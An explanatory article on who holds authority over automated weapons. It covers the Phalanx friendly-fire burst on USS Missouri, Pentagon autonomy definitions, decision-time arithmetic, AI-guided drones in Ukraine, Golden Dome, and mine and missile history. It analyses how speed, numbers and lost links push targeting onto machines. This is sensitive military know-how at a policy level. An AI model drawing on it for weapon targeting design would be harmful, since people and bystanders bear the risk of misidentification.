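# Who controls automated weapons, and on what terms

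## What authority over an automated weapon consists of

An automated weapon is one in which a machine carries out some or all of the steps of an attack. Examples include contact mines, homing torpedoes, shipboard anti-missile guns and drones that recognise vehicles by camera. Armed forces have used the simplest kinds since the nineteenth century. People still decide what such a weapon may attack, when to turn it on and what happens after a mistake, but one person rarely makes all of these decisions. Military staffs, their suppliers and governments at the United Nations disagree about who should make each decision, and about whether a person with formal authority over a decision can actually make it in the seconds available.

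On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an anti-missile gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, running in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of radar decoys and hit the battleship USS Missouri. At least five people had a part in the firing: an engineer who wrote the program that picks out threats, whoever on Jarrett set the gun to automatic, the operator who could override it, the British sailor whose missile alarm, on one account, prompted the decoys, and the sailor on Missouri who launched them.

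Nobody was hurt. The gun was a Phalanx, a radar-guided 20mm cannon that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles, and the decoys were chaff, a standard countermeasure against radar-guided missiles. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship, one of which went through a bulkhead and a guest berth, according to the Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*. The Department says the gun fired during the engagement in which HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile, and attributes the burst to a malfunction. But The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that afternoon, after HMS Exeter mistook smoke from a dynamited oil well for a missile launch. A malfunction would suggest that whoever built or maintained the gun was at fault, but if the gun worked as designed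 and locked on to the chaff, the question becomes why it was left in automatic with a friendly ship two or three miles away.

Authority, control and accountability were separate in this case. Authority is the recognised right to decide whether and how to use a weapon. Control is the practical ability to change what the weapon does, with or without that right. Accountability is the duty to answer for the result, with consequences if the answer is inadequate. Jarrett's command had authority over the gun's mode, but several groups had some control over the gun. The operator had an override, but the gun fired only a quick burst, and Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the Navy wants "automated responses that exceed human reaction times" from such guns. Missouri's crew had no right to direct Jarrett's gun, but in practice they changed where it fired. The engineers had decided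 years earlier what the gun would treat as a threat, but they had no right to order fire in the Gulf. The Department's account names nobody who had to answer for the burst.

### The engagement sequence

Soldiers use the terms "detect-to-engage sequence" and "kill chain" for the series of steps between the first sign of an object and the attack on it, as Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. Work was US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017. The sequence can conveniently be divided into six steps: detect, track, identify, select, fire, and assess.

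Detection happens when a sensor registers something, such as a radar echo or a noise in the water. Tracking joins successive detections into a path with a speed and a heading, which alone may show whether the object is approaching the ship. Identification determines what the object is and whose it is. Information from outside the sensor, such as a flight plan or the known position of a friendly vessel, can matter more here than the sensor's own data. Selection marks the object for attack. Firing releases the weapon, and if it is a missile, someone may be able to call it off in flight. Assessment determines whether the attack worked, and the sequence then either ends or starts again.

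Even if a program identifies targets well, someone or something must still decide which to attack. A crew can know that an aircraft is hostile and still have reason not to fire, because it is flying away or because the rules of engagement (the orders on when, where and against whom a force may fire) forbid it. Identification and selection are easy to confuse, and the US Department of Defense defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement.

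The Phalanx can run all six steps. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a technical description of the gun, says that it searches, detects, tracks, evaluates for threat, fires and assesses kills, and that an operator can disengage a target by manual override. In manual mode, the program still finds the object, classes it as a threat and recommends fire, and the operator then pulls the trigger. Manual mode therefore returns only one of the six steps to a person, who relies on the machine's identification. The gun is still used in combat. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Military Times, 2024) reported that the destroyer used one against the missile in January 2024. The defence official who confirmed this would not discuss why the ship's longer-range weapons had not dealt with the missile first.

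### Five powers

Authority over a weapon like this divides into five powers, and different people can hold each of them.

Whoever sets the rules decides beforehand what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Engineers set some of these rules when they write the criteria for a threat, and commanders and crews set others when they enter limits for a particular mission.

The power to switch on an automated weapon matters because whoever holds it has to weigh the risk of firing at the wrong thing against the risk of not firing under attack, before knowing which danger will arise. Jarrett shows the decision going wrong in the first way, and USS Stark, the American frigate that an Iraqi aircraft attacked with Exocet missiles in 1987, shows it going wrong in the second. Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, said afterwards that he had kept the Phalanx in manual mode and had no time to change it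 to automatic, according to the Associated Press' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* says the gun went into standby at about 21:08, around the moment the pilot fired the second missile. Investigators also suspected that the gun was not in full working order, since it should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode, so the choice of mode may not fully explain the failure.

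An operator may have the power to approve an automated weapon's fire or only the power to veto it. If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval will not fire, but one subject only to a veto will. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both arrangements in the US Army's Patriot air defence missile system, whose crews can switch between them by changing mode.

The power to modify belongs to whoever can alter the weapon's software or hardware after it enters service. A new version of the target-recognition program can change what the weapon attacks, even when the commander gives the same order as before. The Pentagon therefore requires a fresh senior review when an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, environments or target sets have changed substantially. Private firms can hold this power too, as a June 2026 presidential memorandum implies. The White House's *Fact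 Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum describes an order that no entity, "commercial or otherwise", be able to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval.

The fifth power is to hold people to account. A superior, an inquiry or a court has this power over those who exercised the other four by setting the rules, switching the weapon on, letting it fire or altering it. Work holds that humans remain responsible for the use of force and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. US policy puts a duty of care on those who authorize the use of a weapon, direct its use or operate it. On Jarrett, that would cover the captain and the operator, but not obviously the person who wrote the threat program, whose work falls under separate requirements for design and testing.

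### Three classes of weapon

The United States sorts weapons by how much of the sequence they complete without a person. The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, first issued its policy in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The definitions here come from the department's 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The June 2026 memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

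A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let an operator end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon's latest wording drops "human" before "operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it looks.

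By these definitions, the Phalanx is semi-autonomous in manual mode and a supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode. The burst that hit Missouri also shows a weakness in the definition of the supervised class, which depends on what the designers provided for. A weapon with an override meets that definition even if, in a particular incident, nobody could have reached the override in time.

Two attacks on ships show what separates the classes. In one, a captain finds an enemy destroyer on radar, decides to sink it and fires a homing missile. In the other, a commander launches a loitering weapon, a munition that flies over an area until it finds something to attack, and sends it to search a stretch of sea for enemy warships of certain types.

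| Step | Homing missile at a chosen ship | Loitering weapon over a search area |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Crew, by radar; the missile's seeker later picks up the ship again | Weapon's sensors |
| Track | Crew, then the missile | Weapon |
| Identify | Crew | Weapon, by comparing signatures with a stored list |
| Select | Captain, before launch | Weapon, after launch |
| Fire | Captain | Commander launches; the weapon begins the attack itself |
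| Assess | Crew | Crew, if anyone has a view of the area |

Both weapons fly the last miles alone, and a witness on the target ship could not tell them apart. They differ in the order of events. According to Work, a person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, while an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it. The captain knew which ship would be hit, while the commander knew a type of ship, an area and a length of time. Specifying a type of ship is not enough for a weapon to count as semi-autonomous, because the Pentagon accepts a particular flotilla as a specific target group but not a general class of target, such as a model of tank.

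The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not always clear in practice. Some homing missiles start looking for their target only after launch, and the chosen ship may have moved by then. The Pentagon still counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the likelihood that only the selected target is in the seeker's view. A semi-autonomous missile could still sink a ferry that sails into that view. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the commander's original choice still covers those tanks.

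A weapon's class also depends on the policy for using it. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission under one supervising operator. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision to attack, according to Just Security. A change of policy could move the same drone into another class.

Much of the public debate instead uses the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop." With a human in the loop, the system completes a task and waits for a person before it continues. With a human on the loop, it continues while a person watches and can abort. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" with the supervised one. The match is loose because the homing missile is semi-autonomous but doesn't wait for a person after launch. The captain was in the loop only for target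 selection, so the phrase means little unless it's clear which step it refers to.

Some people in the debate want a person to be able to intervene at every step. Work points out that US policy has never required this and argues that it should not. His example is a dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition strikes within seconds, so supervising every one would take 40 operators. He adds that such a rule might push commanders back to unguided bombs, which miss more often. The argument is good for the last seconds of an attack on a group that somebody has already chosen. It is weaker for a weapon that searches for a long time, where a radio link could give a person a chance to look first. Work concedes this but objects that the link would add cost and a new weakness an enemy could exploit.

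### A short chronology

- Mid-nineteenth century: contact mines. Any ship that touches one sets it off, whatever its flag. The Pentagon's definitions of autonomy leave mines out.
- 1943: the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that located German submarines through hydrophones around its midsection and steered toward the sound. Work counts it as the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions in the engagement itself.
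- 1958: SAGE, a computer network that turned radar reports from around the United States into tracks and showed operators which air defences could reach them.
- 1980s: Patriot on land and the Aegis combat system at sea, both with modes in which the computer can run an engagement under supervision.
- 1980s and 1990s: search-and-attack munitions, among them Israel's Harpy, which hunts for radar transmitters.
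- 2020s: learned image recognition, in which software trained on example pictures picks out targets. Russia fielded the V2U in February 2025, a drone that can reportedly choose and attack targets with no radio link. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb that June, operators picked the targets and onboard vision helped the drones finish the attack after losing the signal.
- 2026: language models, programs that produce text and plans, enter the dispute over targeting. In February the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over, among other things, the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Just Security also points to the war in Iran, where AI software has automated or advised on steps that come before and after a weapon fires.

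The mine contained no computer, but somebody chose where to lay it, and nobody could stop it once a hull touched it. Every later entry moved another part of the sequence into a machine, using techniques that have little in common. Did the changes in technique also change who holds the five powers and how well they can use them, or has the same dispute recurred each time with new equipment?

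## Why speed, numbers and lost links push decisions onto machines

An operator's power to approve or veto a shot matters only if there is time to use it. The time available depends mostly on distance and speed, so one can calculate it for a simple case.

### The seconds available

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile at distance R_d, flying straight at the ship at speed v. The crew must destroy it no closer than R_min, because wreckage from a nearer hit could still strike the ship. The missile reaches that line after (R_d − R_min)/v seconds. The ship's interceptor flies at speed u and needs R_min/u seconds to get there, so it has to leave that much earlier. The system also spends some time of its own, t_s, on confirming the track, aiming and launching. Whatever remains is the time t for a human decision:

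t = (R_d − R_min)/v − R_min/u − t_s

If a ship detects a missile 25 km away and must intercept it at least 2 km out, the crew's time to decide depends on the missile's speed. At 300 m/s, a little under the speed of sound, the missile takes about 77 seconds to reach the 2 km limit. An interceptor flying at 900 m/s needs about 2 of those seconds to get there and the ship's system needs 10 to react, which leaves the crew about 64. At 1,000 m/s the missile takes 23 seconds and the crew has about 11. These are round numbers for illustration and describe no particular ship, but 25 km is a realistic detection range for a missile that skims the sea. The curve of the Earth hides a missile 3 metres above the waves from a radar 20 metres up until it is about that close.

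| Target speed | Time to decide if detected at 25 km | Ten-second decisions that fit | Time to decide if detected at 50 km | Ten-second decisions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m/s | 141 s | 14 | 308 s | 30 |
| 300 m/s | 64 s | 6 | 148 s | 14 |
| 1,000 m/s | 11 s | 1 | 36 s | 3 |
| 1,700 m/s | 1 s | 0 | 16 s | 1 |

The slowest of these is close to the 550 km/h top speed that Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year* (2026) gives for the Geran-3, a Russian jet-powered attack drone. The fastest is about five times the speed of sound, the usual threshold for calling a missile hypersonic.

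The formula assumes that one shot is enough. If the crew wants to check whether the first interceptor hit and still have time for another shot, the first intercept has to happen farther out. If the check takes five seconds and the second launch needs no new reaction time, the crew has 55 seconds to decide on the first shot against the 300 m/s missile, instead of 64. Against the 1,000 m/s missile, the decision time comes out at about minus 4 seconds, so even a fully automatic ship would get only one shot.

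Rich Calabrese is a director at Lockheed Martin, which makes the Aegis naval combat system. He said in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis* that events move so fast "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop". The operator instead has "command by negation", or a veto. Lockheed sells the automation, so Calabrese is not a neutral source. The arithmetic supports his claim for fast missiles, but a trained crew with 64 seconds and one target could reasonably approve the shot itself.

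### More targets than one person can judge

If n targets arrive together and each decision takes s seconds, a single operator needs n × s seconds. Eight missiles at ten seconds each require 80 seconds, but if the missiles fly at 300 m/s, the operator has only 64. The operator can therefore decide on only six of the eight.

Attackers know this and send weapons in bulk. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, describes hundreds of drones and scores of missiles and guided bombs a night over Ukraine. The drones are also getting faster. Russia launched 1,400 jet-powered drones in the first months of 2026, compared with 180 in all of 2025, according to Defence Blog. Propeller drones are still more common overall, but a Ukrainian air force spokesman said in August that jets made up as many as two-thirds of the drones in some strikes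 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*). Each crew faces only part of a night's attack, because the targets are spread over a large country and several hours, but operators are overwhelmed when too many weapons come within reach at once.

Adding operators helps up to a point. Two people could clear the eight missiles in 40 seconds, but they would have to divide the targets, either by talking or by using a program that assigns them, so that they don't both shoot at one missile and leave another alone. Extra operators don't help when the time available is shorter than one decision takes, as at 1,700 m/s, where each of ten operators would have one second.

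The ship's equipment may also reach its limit before its crew does. Some naval missiles need the ship to light up the target with a radar beam in the last phase of flight. American destroyers have three illuminators for this and cruisers have four, according to The War Zone. Newer missiles carry their own radar, so the ship can have more of them in flight at once. A person who approves them one at a time is then more likely to be the slowest part of the process.

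Longer-range sensors increase only the first term of the formula. Each extra kilometre of detection range adds 3.3 seconds against the slower missile and one second against the faster. Doubling the radar's height to 40 metres would move the horizon for the sea-skimming missile from about 25 km to about 33 km, which adds 8 seconds at 1,000 m/s. A radar on an aircraft reaches much farther, and Calabrese said that Aegis can now engage targets using data from sensors outside the ship. The crew then depends on a data link, which an enemy can jam. Detecting an object earlier also doesn't identify it, and no radar gives early warning of a drone launched from a truck two streets away.

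Operators can also keep up by making fewer decisions. An operator who sees 40 drones approaching from enemy territory can approve fire on the whole group, which might take no longer than approving fire on one. This works well when everything in the group is hostile, but if the group includes a returning friendly aircraft, the operator has also approved firing on it.

Attackers who are short of soldiers also have a reason to automate. A drone that needs a pilot for its whole flight ties up one trained soldier per attack, and Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, found that the Ukrainian military's central aim was to take people out of direct combat. Progress toward having one pilot control many drones has been modest. Kostiuk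 and colleagues report that units using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer usually fly three to eight drones at a time, and that soldiers at the front remain wary of larger groups because the drones must stay in contact with each other despite jamming.

### When the radio link fails

Most small attack drones in Ukraine began as remote-controlled aircraft. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches video from its camera and steers it into the target by radio. Each side learned to jam the other's signal with radio noise. During 2023, jammers shrank from truck-mounted systems weighing several tons to devices weighing 1 to 30 kg, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. The link is weakest just before impact, when the drone flies low behind terrain and close to any jammers protecting the target.

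One answer to lost links was to let the drone finish the attack without its pilot. Engineers add a small computer with its own camera beside the flight electronics. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a vehicle on the video and locks on to it. The computer then tracks that part of the picture and steers toward it for the last few hundred metres, with or without a signal. Basic versions follow visual contrast and cannot tell a tank from a tractor. The Kyiv Independent compared them to the focus tracking on an ordinary digital camera. More advanced versions use models trained on images to classify objects, which helps them stay on the target in cluttered scenes.

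The pilot still chooses the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous, like a homing missile. But once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call off the attack, and the drone will continue toward a truck even if civilians have since walked up to it.

CSIS reports success rates of around 10 to 20 percent for manual drones and 70 to 80 percent for those that navigate the last stretch themselves, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. These figures come partly from people who make or use the equipment, and Ukrainian forces count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough. Even half that improvement would be a strong reason to adopt self-guided drones. Manual drones can miss because of jamming, but also because the pilot is tired, frightened or badly trained (Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the self-guided versions in 30 minutes to a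 day.

About 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or roughly half of one percent, were AI-guided. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on short-range FPVs and to 2026 on longer-range "middle-strike" drones. *Smart weapons*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in combat use and more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones. The ministry's goal is to equip every drone at the front with AI. These counts of products and manufacturers show that the technology is spreading fast, but they don't measure the share of attacks that now end under a program's control.

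The middle-strike drones automate more of the attack than the FPVs do. The defence ministry explained in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) that an operator flies the drone to a chosen grid square, where the onboard system takes over. The system finds its position by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite pictures. It then searches the video for military equipment, puts a tracking marker on "a valid target" and dives. On that description, the person picks an area and a kind of target, and the program picks the vehicle. That would make the drone an autonomous weapon by the American definition, unless someone confirms the target before the dive.

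Ukraine's rules require such a confirmation. The ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets in the final stages, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026), although the same article finds no official policy on autonomous weapons. Kostiuk and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that humans kept control of lethal decisions. But an operator can verify a target only over a working link, and the onboard system exists for places where the link may not work. Either the drones keep enough of a connection for a final check, or crews sometimes attack without that check.

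At least one Ukrainian unit may have deliberately used drones with no link to any operator. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten such quadcopters flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024, and that a later inspection found "a couple of soldiers, and one truck" hit. UNITED24 Media notes that the claim rests on his account alone. On the Russian side, Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that Ukrainian investigators had found an Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition code in a drone's wreckage. The code shows that the drone could recognise objects, but it doesn't by itself prove that no pilot chose the target.

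Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin cable that carries its video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam, and a person can steer it or turn it away until it hits. By September 2026, these made up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that the army as a whole received 374,000 through state contracts in 2025 and more than 92 percent of that number again by April 2026. These figures are far firmer than any for AI guidance.

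The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly, and each drone still needs a pilot. Kostiuk and colleagues give a usual range of 10 to 25 km for the Russian versions, with reports of up to 65 km. Middle-strike drones attack supply lines as far as 200 km behind the front, well beyond the cable's reported range, so a force that expects jamming there has much less choice about handing decisions to the drone.

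### Ninety seconds in space

The tightest time limit in the current American debate comes from Golden Dome, a missile shield that the United States plans to build partly in orbit. Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's AI work, cited the project in March 2026 while explaining the department's quarrel with Anthropic. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that interceptors in space would have 90 seconds to find and hit a missile travelling at five times the speed of sound, and that automation was unavoidable because nobody could put people in orbit to do it. He used the same figure for a barrage of hypersonic missiles aimed at American forces.

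An operator on the ground could approve a shot from orbit by radio, so the main constraint is time. In *The "Golden Dome"*, the physicist Frederick Lamb (2026) of the University of Illinois considers interceptors that hit intercontinental missiles while their engines are still burning. A solid-fuelled missile typically burns for about 170 seconds, and one fired at Seattle from the nearest Russian base would need to burn for only 150. The defence probably could not fire, even automatically, until 45 seconds after ignition. It would usually need another 30 seconds or more to establish that the rocket is an intercontinental missile on an attack course.

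By then 75 seconds have passed, and 75 to 95 remain for the interceptor to reach its target. Michael's 90 seconds roughly matches the time left, but most of that is flying time, so it corresponds to the first term of the ship's formula and not to t. A human decision would have to fit into the 30 seconds of assessment, alongside the work of the sensors. The comparison is loose, because Michael did not say which phase of flight he meant and Lamb did not study hypersonic missiles in general. Still, on Lamb's figures, the case for automating this particular weapon is stronger than Michael made it.

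Lamb also shows that designers set part of the time limit. With 30 seconds for assessment and one interceptor per missile, defending the continental United States would take 4,000 interceptors in orbit against a single missile and 40,000 against ten. Allowing more time to decide would require many more, because an interceptor that leaves later cannot fly as far, so one must already be closer to the missile. As a rough guide, cutting the flight from 75 seconds to 60 shortens an interceptor's reach by a fifth and the area it covers by over a third, so the defence would need about 50% more interceptors. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in July 2025 that the technology for space-based interceptors exists. His statement addresses doubts about the physics, but not about how many interceptors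 would be needed to give people time to decide.

SecurityWeek reported that Michael has called this kind of automatic counterattack low-risk "because it's in space". He is right that there are no bystanders there to confuse with a target. But rockets also launch satellites, and Lamb warns that such a short decision time would make interceptors more likely to fire by mistake. Shooting down another country's satellite launch would be serious even if the wreckage hurt nobody.

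### Opponents who delegate first

Deadlines can come from the other side's choices as well as from missiles, jammers and orbits. Suppose two forces each need ten seconds for a person to approve a shot, and one of them starts letting its machines fire without approval. In a duel between launchers that can see each other, that side now shoots ten seconds earlier. The other side can accept the disadvantage or delegate too. If both delegate, neither has an advantage, and both have given up human approval. American planners were already arguing over automated air defence in the 1950s, and the same pressure applies to launch on warning, the policy of firing nuclear missiles before incoming ones land.

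Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to limit autonomous weapons, but it accepts in its April 2026 paper that whichever side observes, decides and acts faster has a structural advantage. Kostiuk and colleagues go further and write that the future advantage depends on who first brings AI into drone warfare on a mass scale.

Commanders face real pressure to delegate decisions to machines, but delegating also puts their own forces at risk. Machines that fire early also fire early at the wrong things, and the force that owns them suffers for it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, measures the danger by how much damage a weapon can do between when it starts to go wrong and when a person can correct it. If the weapon waits for approval before each attack, the damage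 can be limited to a single shot. An autonomous weapon might continue until it runs out of ammunition, and every other weapon with the same software could fail in the same way at the same time. A commander who delegates to gain ten seconds takes on that risk whatever the enemy does.

A different danger arises when both sides' machines work as intended. Scharre compares it to a stock market flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another faster than anyone can follow. On 6 May 2010, a large automated sale helped set off a fall of about 9 percent in the main American share index within minutes, though prices soon recovered most of the loss. In a military version, one side's system might misclassify a patrol as an attack and fire. The other side's system returns fire, as its rules require, and the first system treats this as confirmation of an attack. If each exchange took three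 seconds and an officer needed 30 seconds to understand what was happening, ten exchanges would take place before the officer could give an order.

Markets have protections that armies lack. In 2010 an exchange in Chicago halted trading in a key contract for five seconds, which was enough for prices to steady, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. No one has the authority to order two hostile forces to pause, and no one can undo the sinking of a ship. However, shares change hands in thousandths of a second, while drones take minutes to cross a battlefield and launchers run out of ammunition. The comparison with markets fits missile batteries and electronic warfare better than slow drones, and it remains an argument from analogy.

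ARI proposes a law that each country could adopt on its own, requiring that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defences would be exempt. The exemption makes sense for a ship with one second to react, but it also covers some of the systems most likely to get into a rapid exchange with enemy systems.

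### When the speed is a choice

Many attacks have no such deadline. A staff planning to bomb a fuel depot may spend days on it, since the depot won't move. Much of the military enthusiasm for AI concerns work of this kind. Kostiuk and colleagues credit software that sifts satellite images and drone video with cutting Ukraine's decision cycle "from days to minutes". The Space Review says Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, has cut the time between spotting a target and striking it from hours to minutes. The earlier pace gave people time to check each target. Commanders shortened it because they wanted to strike more, or sooner, not because a missile was about to hit them.

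A military that chooses to work faster can overload its officers in the same way a missile attack does. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and an officer needs ten minutes to examine each one, the checking takes 167 hours, or about 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. A headquarters with five officers must find more people, approve fewer targets or spend less than two and a half minutes on each. Only the last option weakens the human decision, and the enemy's weapons don't force a commander to choose it.

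Even on a warship, the degree of automation is partly up to the crew. Calabrese said that Aegis could in theory have run without people from the beginning, and that how much it does on its own is "a choice of the warfighters". A captain who expects slow drones can require human approval, then change the setting when faster missiles become likely. That works only if the warning comes early enough, which it did not for the captain of USS Stark.

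Moving targets fall in between. A mobile rocket launcher may fire and drive off within minutes, and a supply convoy may reach cover before staff finish their checks. Delay can let the target escape, and a launcher that escapes may kill people with its next rockets. But the time available depends on how long the target stays in view, and a commander can sometimes extend it by keeping a reconnaissance drone overhead.

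## Limits set before the weapon is switched on

A commander who will have no time to decide during an attack can make part of the decision beforehand by setting what kinds of object the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times, and what will shut it down. Governments have given people advance permission on similar terms, even to use nuclear weapons. But unlike a weapon, which applies whatever limits someone entered, a person with such permission can notice that something looks wrong and hesitate.

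Each limit rules out some mistakes and leaves others possible. If a weapon may attack only tanks, and its sensors can tell a tank from a bus, it won't attack the bus but could still attack an ally's tank. A geographic boundary protects only the people outside it. A time limit matters because the commander's knowledge goes out of date, and a road that was empty at nine may be full of refugees by noon. A cap on the number of attacks can't prevent the first mistake, but it limits how many can follow. Shutdown conditions determine how long a weapon stays dangerous after something goes wrong. A recall signal works only if the radio link does. A timer needs no link, but it won't stop the weapon early if the situation changes.

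### Contact mines and the Hague Convention of 1907

A contact mine has almost none of these limits, since any hull will set it off. Governments tried to add limits in 1907 with Hague Convention VIII. The delegates conceded in the preamble that they could not yet ban contact mines, so they regulated them.

The strictest rules concerned drifting mines. An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stopped controlling it. An anchored mine that broke loose had to become harmless at once, as did a torpedo that missed. Limiting how long a drifting mine stayed dangerous also limited the area it could threaten. In a 2-knot current, a mine drifts 2 nautical miles in an hour and 48 in a day.

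The Convention also required countries that laid mines to take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping, and to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. If they stopped watching a minefield, they had to warn shipowners and other governments where it was, though only "as soon as military exigencies permit". After the war, each country had to remove its own mines. The exception was anchored mines off an enemy's coast. The country that had laid them had to disclose their positions to the enemy, which then cleared its own waters.

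None of this could make a mine distinguish a warship from a merchant ship. The delegates came closest by forbidding the mining of an enemy's coast solely to intercept commercial shipping. Because that rule restricts only the commander's purpose, most commanders could avoid it by citing a second purpose.

The Convention bound its parties only in wars where every belligerent had joined it. According to the legal history *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. It covers only contact mines, not the later influence mines that react to a passing ship without touching it. The same study concludes that the Convention still influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states come to accept as binding through practice.

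Those duties came up again in April 2026, when Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* reported that Iran had mined the Strait of Hormuz from small, fast boats, apparently in the dark and without mapping the mines, and that some had drifted. Much of this came from officials of the United States, which was at war with Iran. If the account is right, Iran had authority over its minefield but very little control, because it could not say where all the mines were. It could not warn ships accurately or clear the strait, and the danger had no set end.

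### CAPTOR, the anti-ship Tomahawk and LOCAAS

CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. It could distinguish one kind of vessel from another. Aircraft or submarines laid it in deep water, where it was anchored to the seabed and listened. When its sonar picked up a hostile submarine, it released a torpedo that homed in on the sound.

Work thinks the risk of a mistaken attack was extremely low, for three reasons. There were no civilian objects at the depths where CAPTOR hunted. Its program ignored surface ships and reacted only to a particular acoustic signature. And the crews of friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and stayed away. VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine* adds that the torpedo could attack only submerged targets, so a merchant ship was in danger only if two filters failed. The safeguards were weakest for a submarine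 from a neutral country. Its crew might not have been told about the minefield, in which case only its acoustic signature would have protected it.

The Navy is now buying a successor to CAPTOR, called Hammerhead, which also waits for preset signatures before it releases a torpedo (Lundquist, *Medusa & Hammerhead to Modernize Underwater Mining*). Unlike CAPTOR, Hammerhead can receive commands remotely (Marine Technology Magazine, 2024), which could let a commander switch off a minefield after laying it. But the Navy also plans to use Hammerhead in busier places. *General Dynamics to provide components to torpedo-based ocean mine for anti-submarine warfare* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) lists chokepoints and contested coastal waters alongside deep-water barriers.

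The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which the Navy fielded in the early 1980s, went looking for its target. A crew fired it toward an enemy ship whose position they had estimated. If the missile found nothing when it arrived, it began to search, and the area it had to cover depended on how far the ship could have sailed in the meantime. If the ship's top speed is v and t is the time since the last sighting, the ship is somewhere in a circle of area

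A = π(vt)²

Suppose the ship can make 30 knots and the missile flies at 480 knots toward a point 240 nautical miles away. The flight takes 30 minutes, in which the ship could move 15 nautical miles in any direction, so the circle where it could be covers about 700 square nautical miles. If the sighting was already ten minutes old at launch, the circle covers about 1,250. The area grows with the square of the time since the sighting, so doubling that time quadruples the area in which the missile could meet the wrong ship.

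The missile flew a winding course through this area, detecting enemy radar signals and using its own radar to lock on to a target, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. Detecting radar signals could help it tell a warship from a tanker, provided the warship had its radar on. The Navy removed these missiles from its warships in 1994, according to CSIS, without ever using one in combat, so nobody knows how well the search would have worked among merchant traffic. The current American anti-ship missile, LRASM, also searches for ships and classifies them against a stored library. It has a data link for in-flight updates, according to TWZ's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile*. These updates can shrink the search area before the search begins.

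LOCAAS, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, was meant to do something similar on land. The Pentagon developed it after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile launchers that fired a ballistic missile and then drove off to hide. It could fly 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but Work writes that the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew larger or longer.

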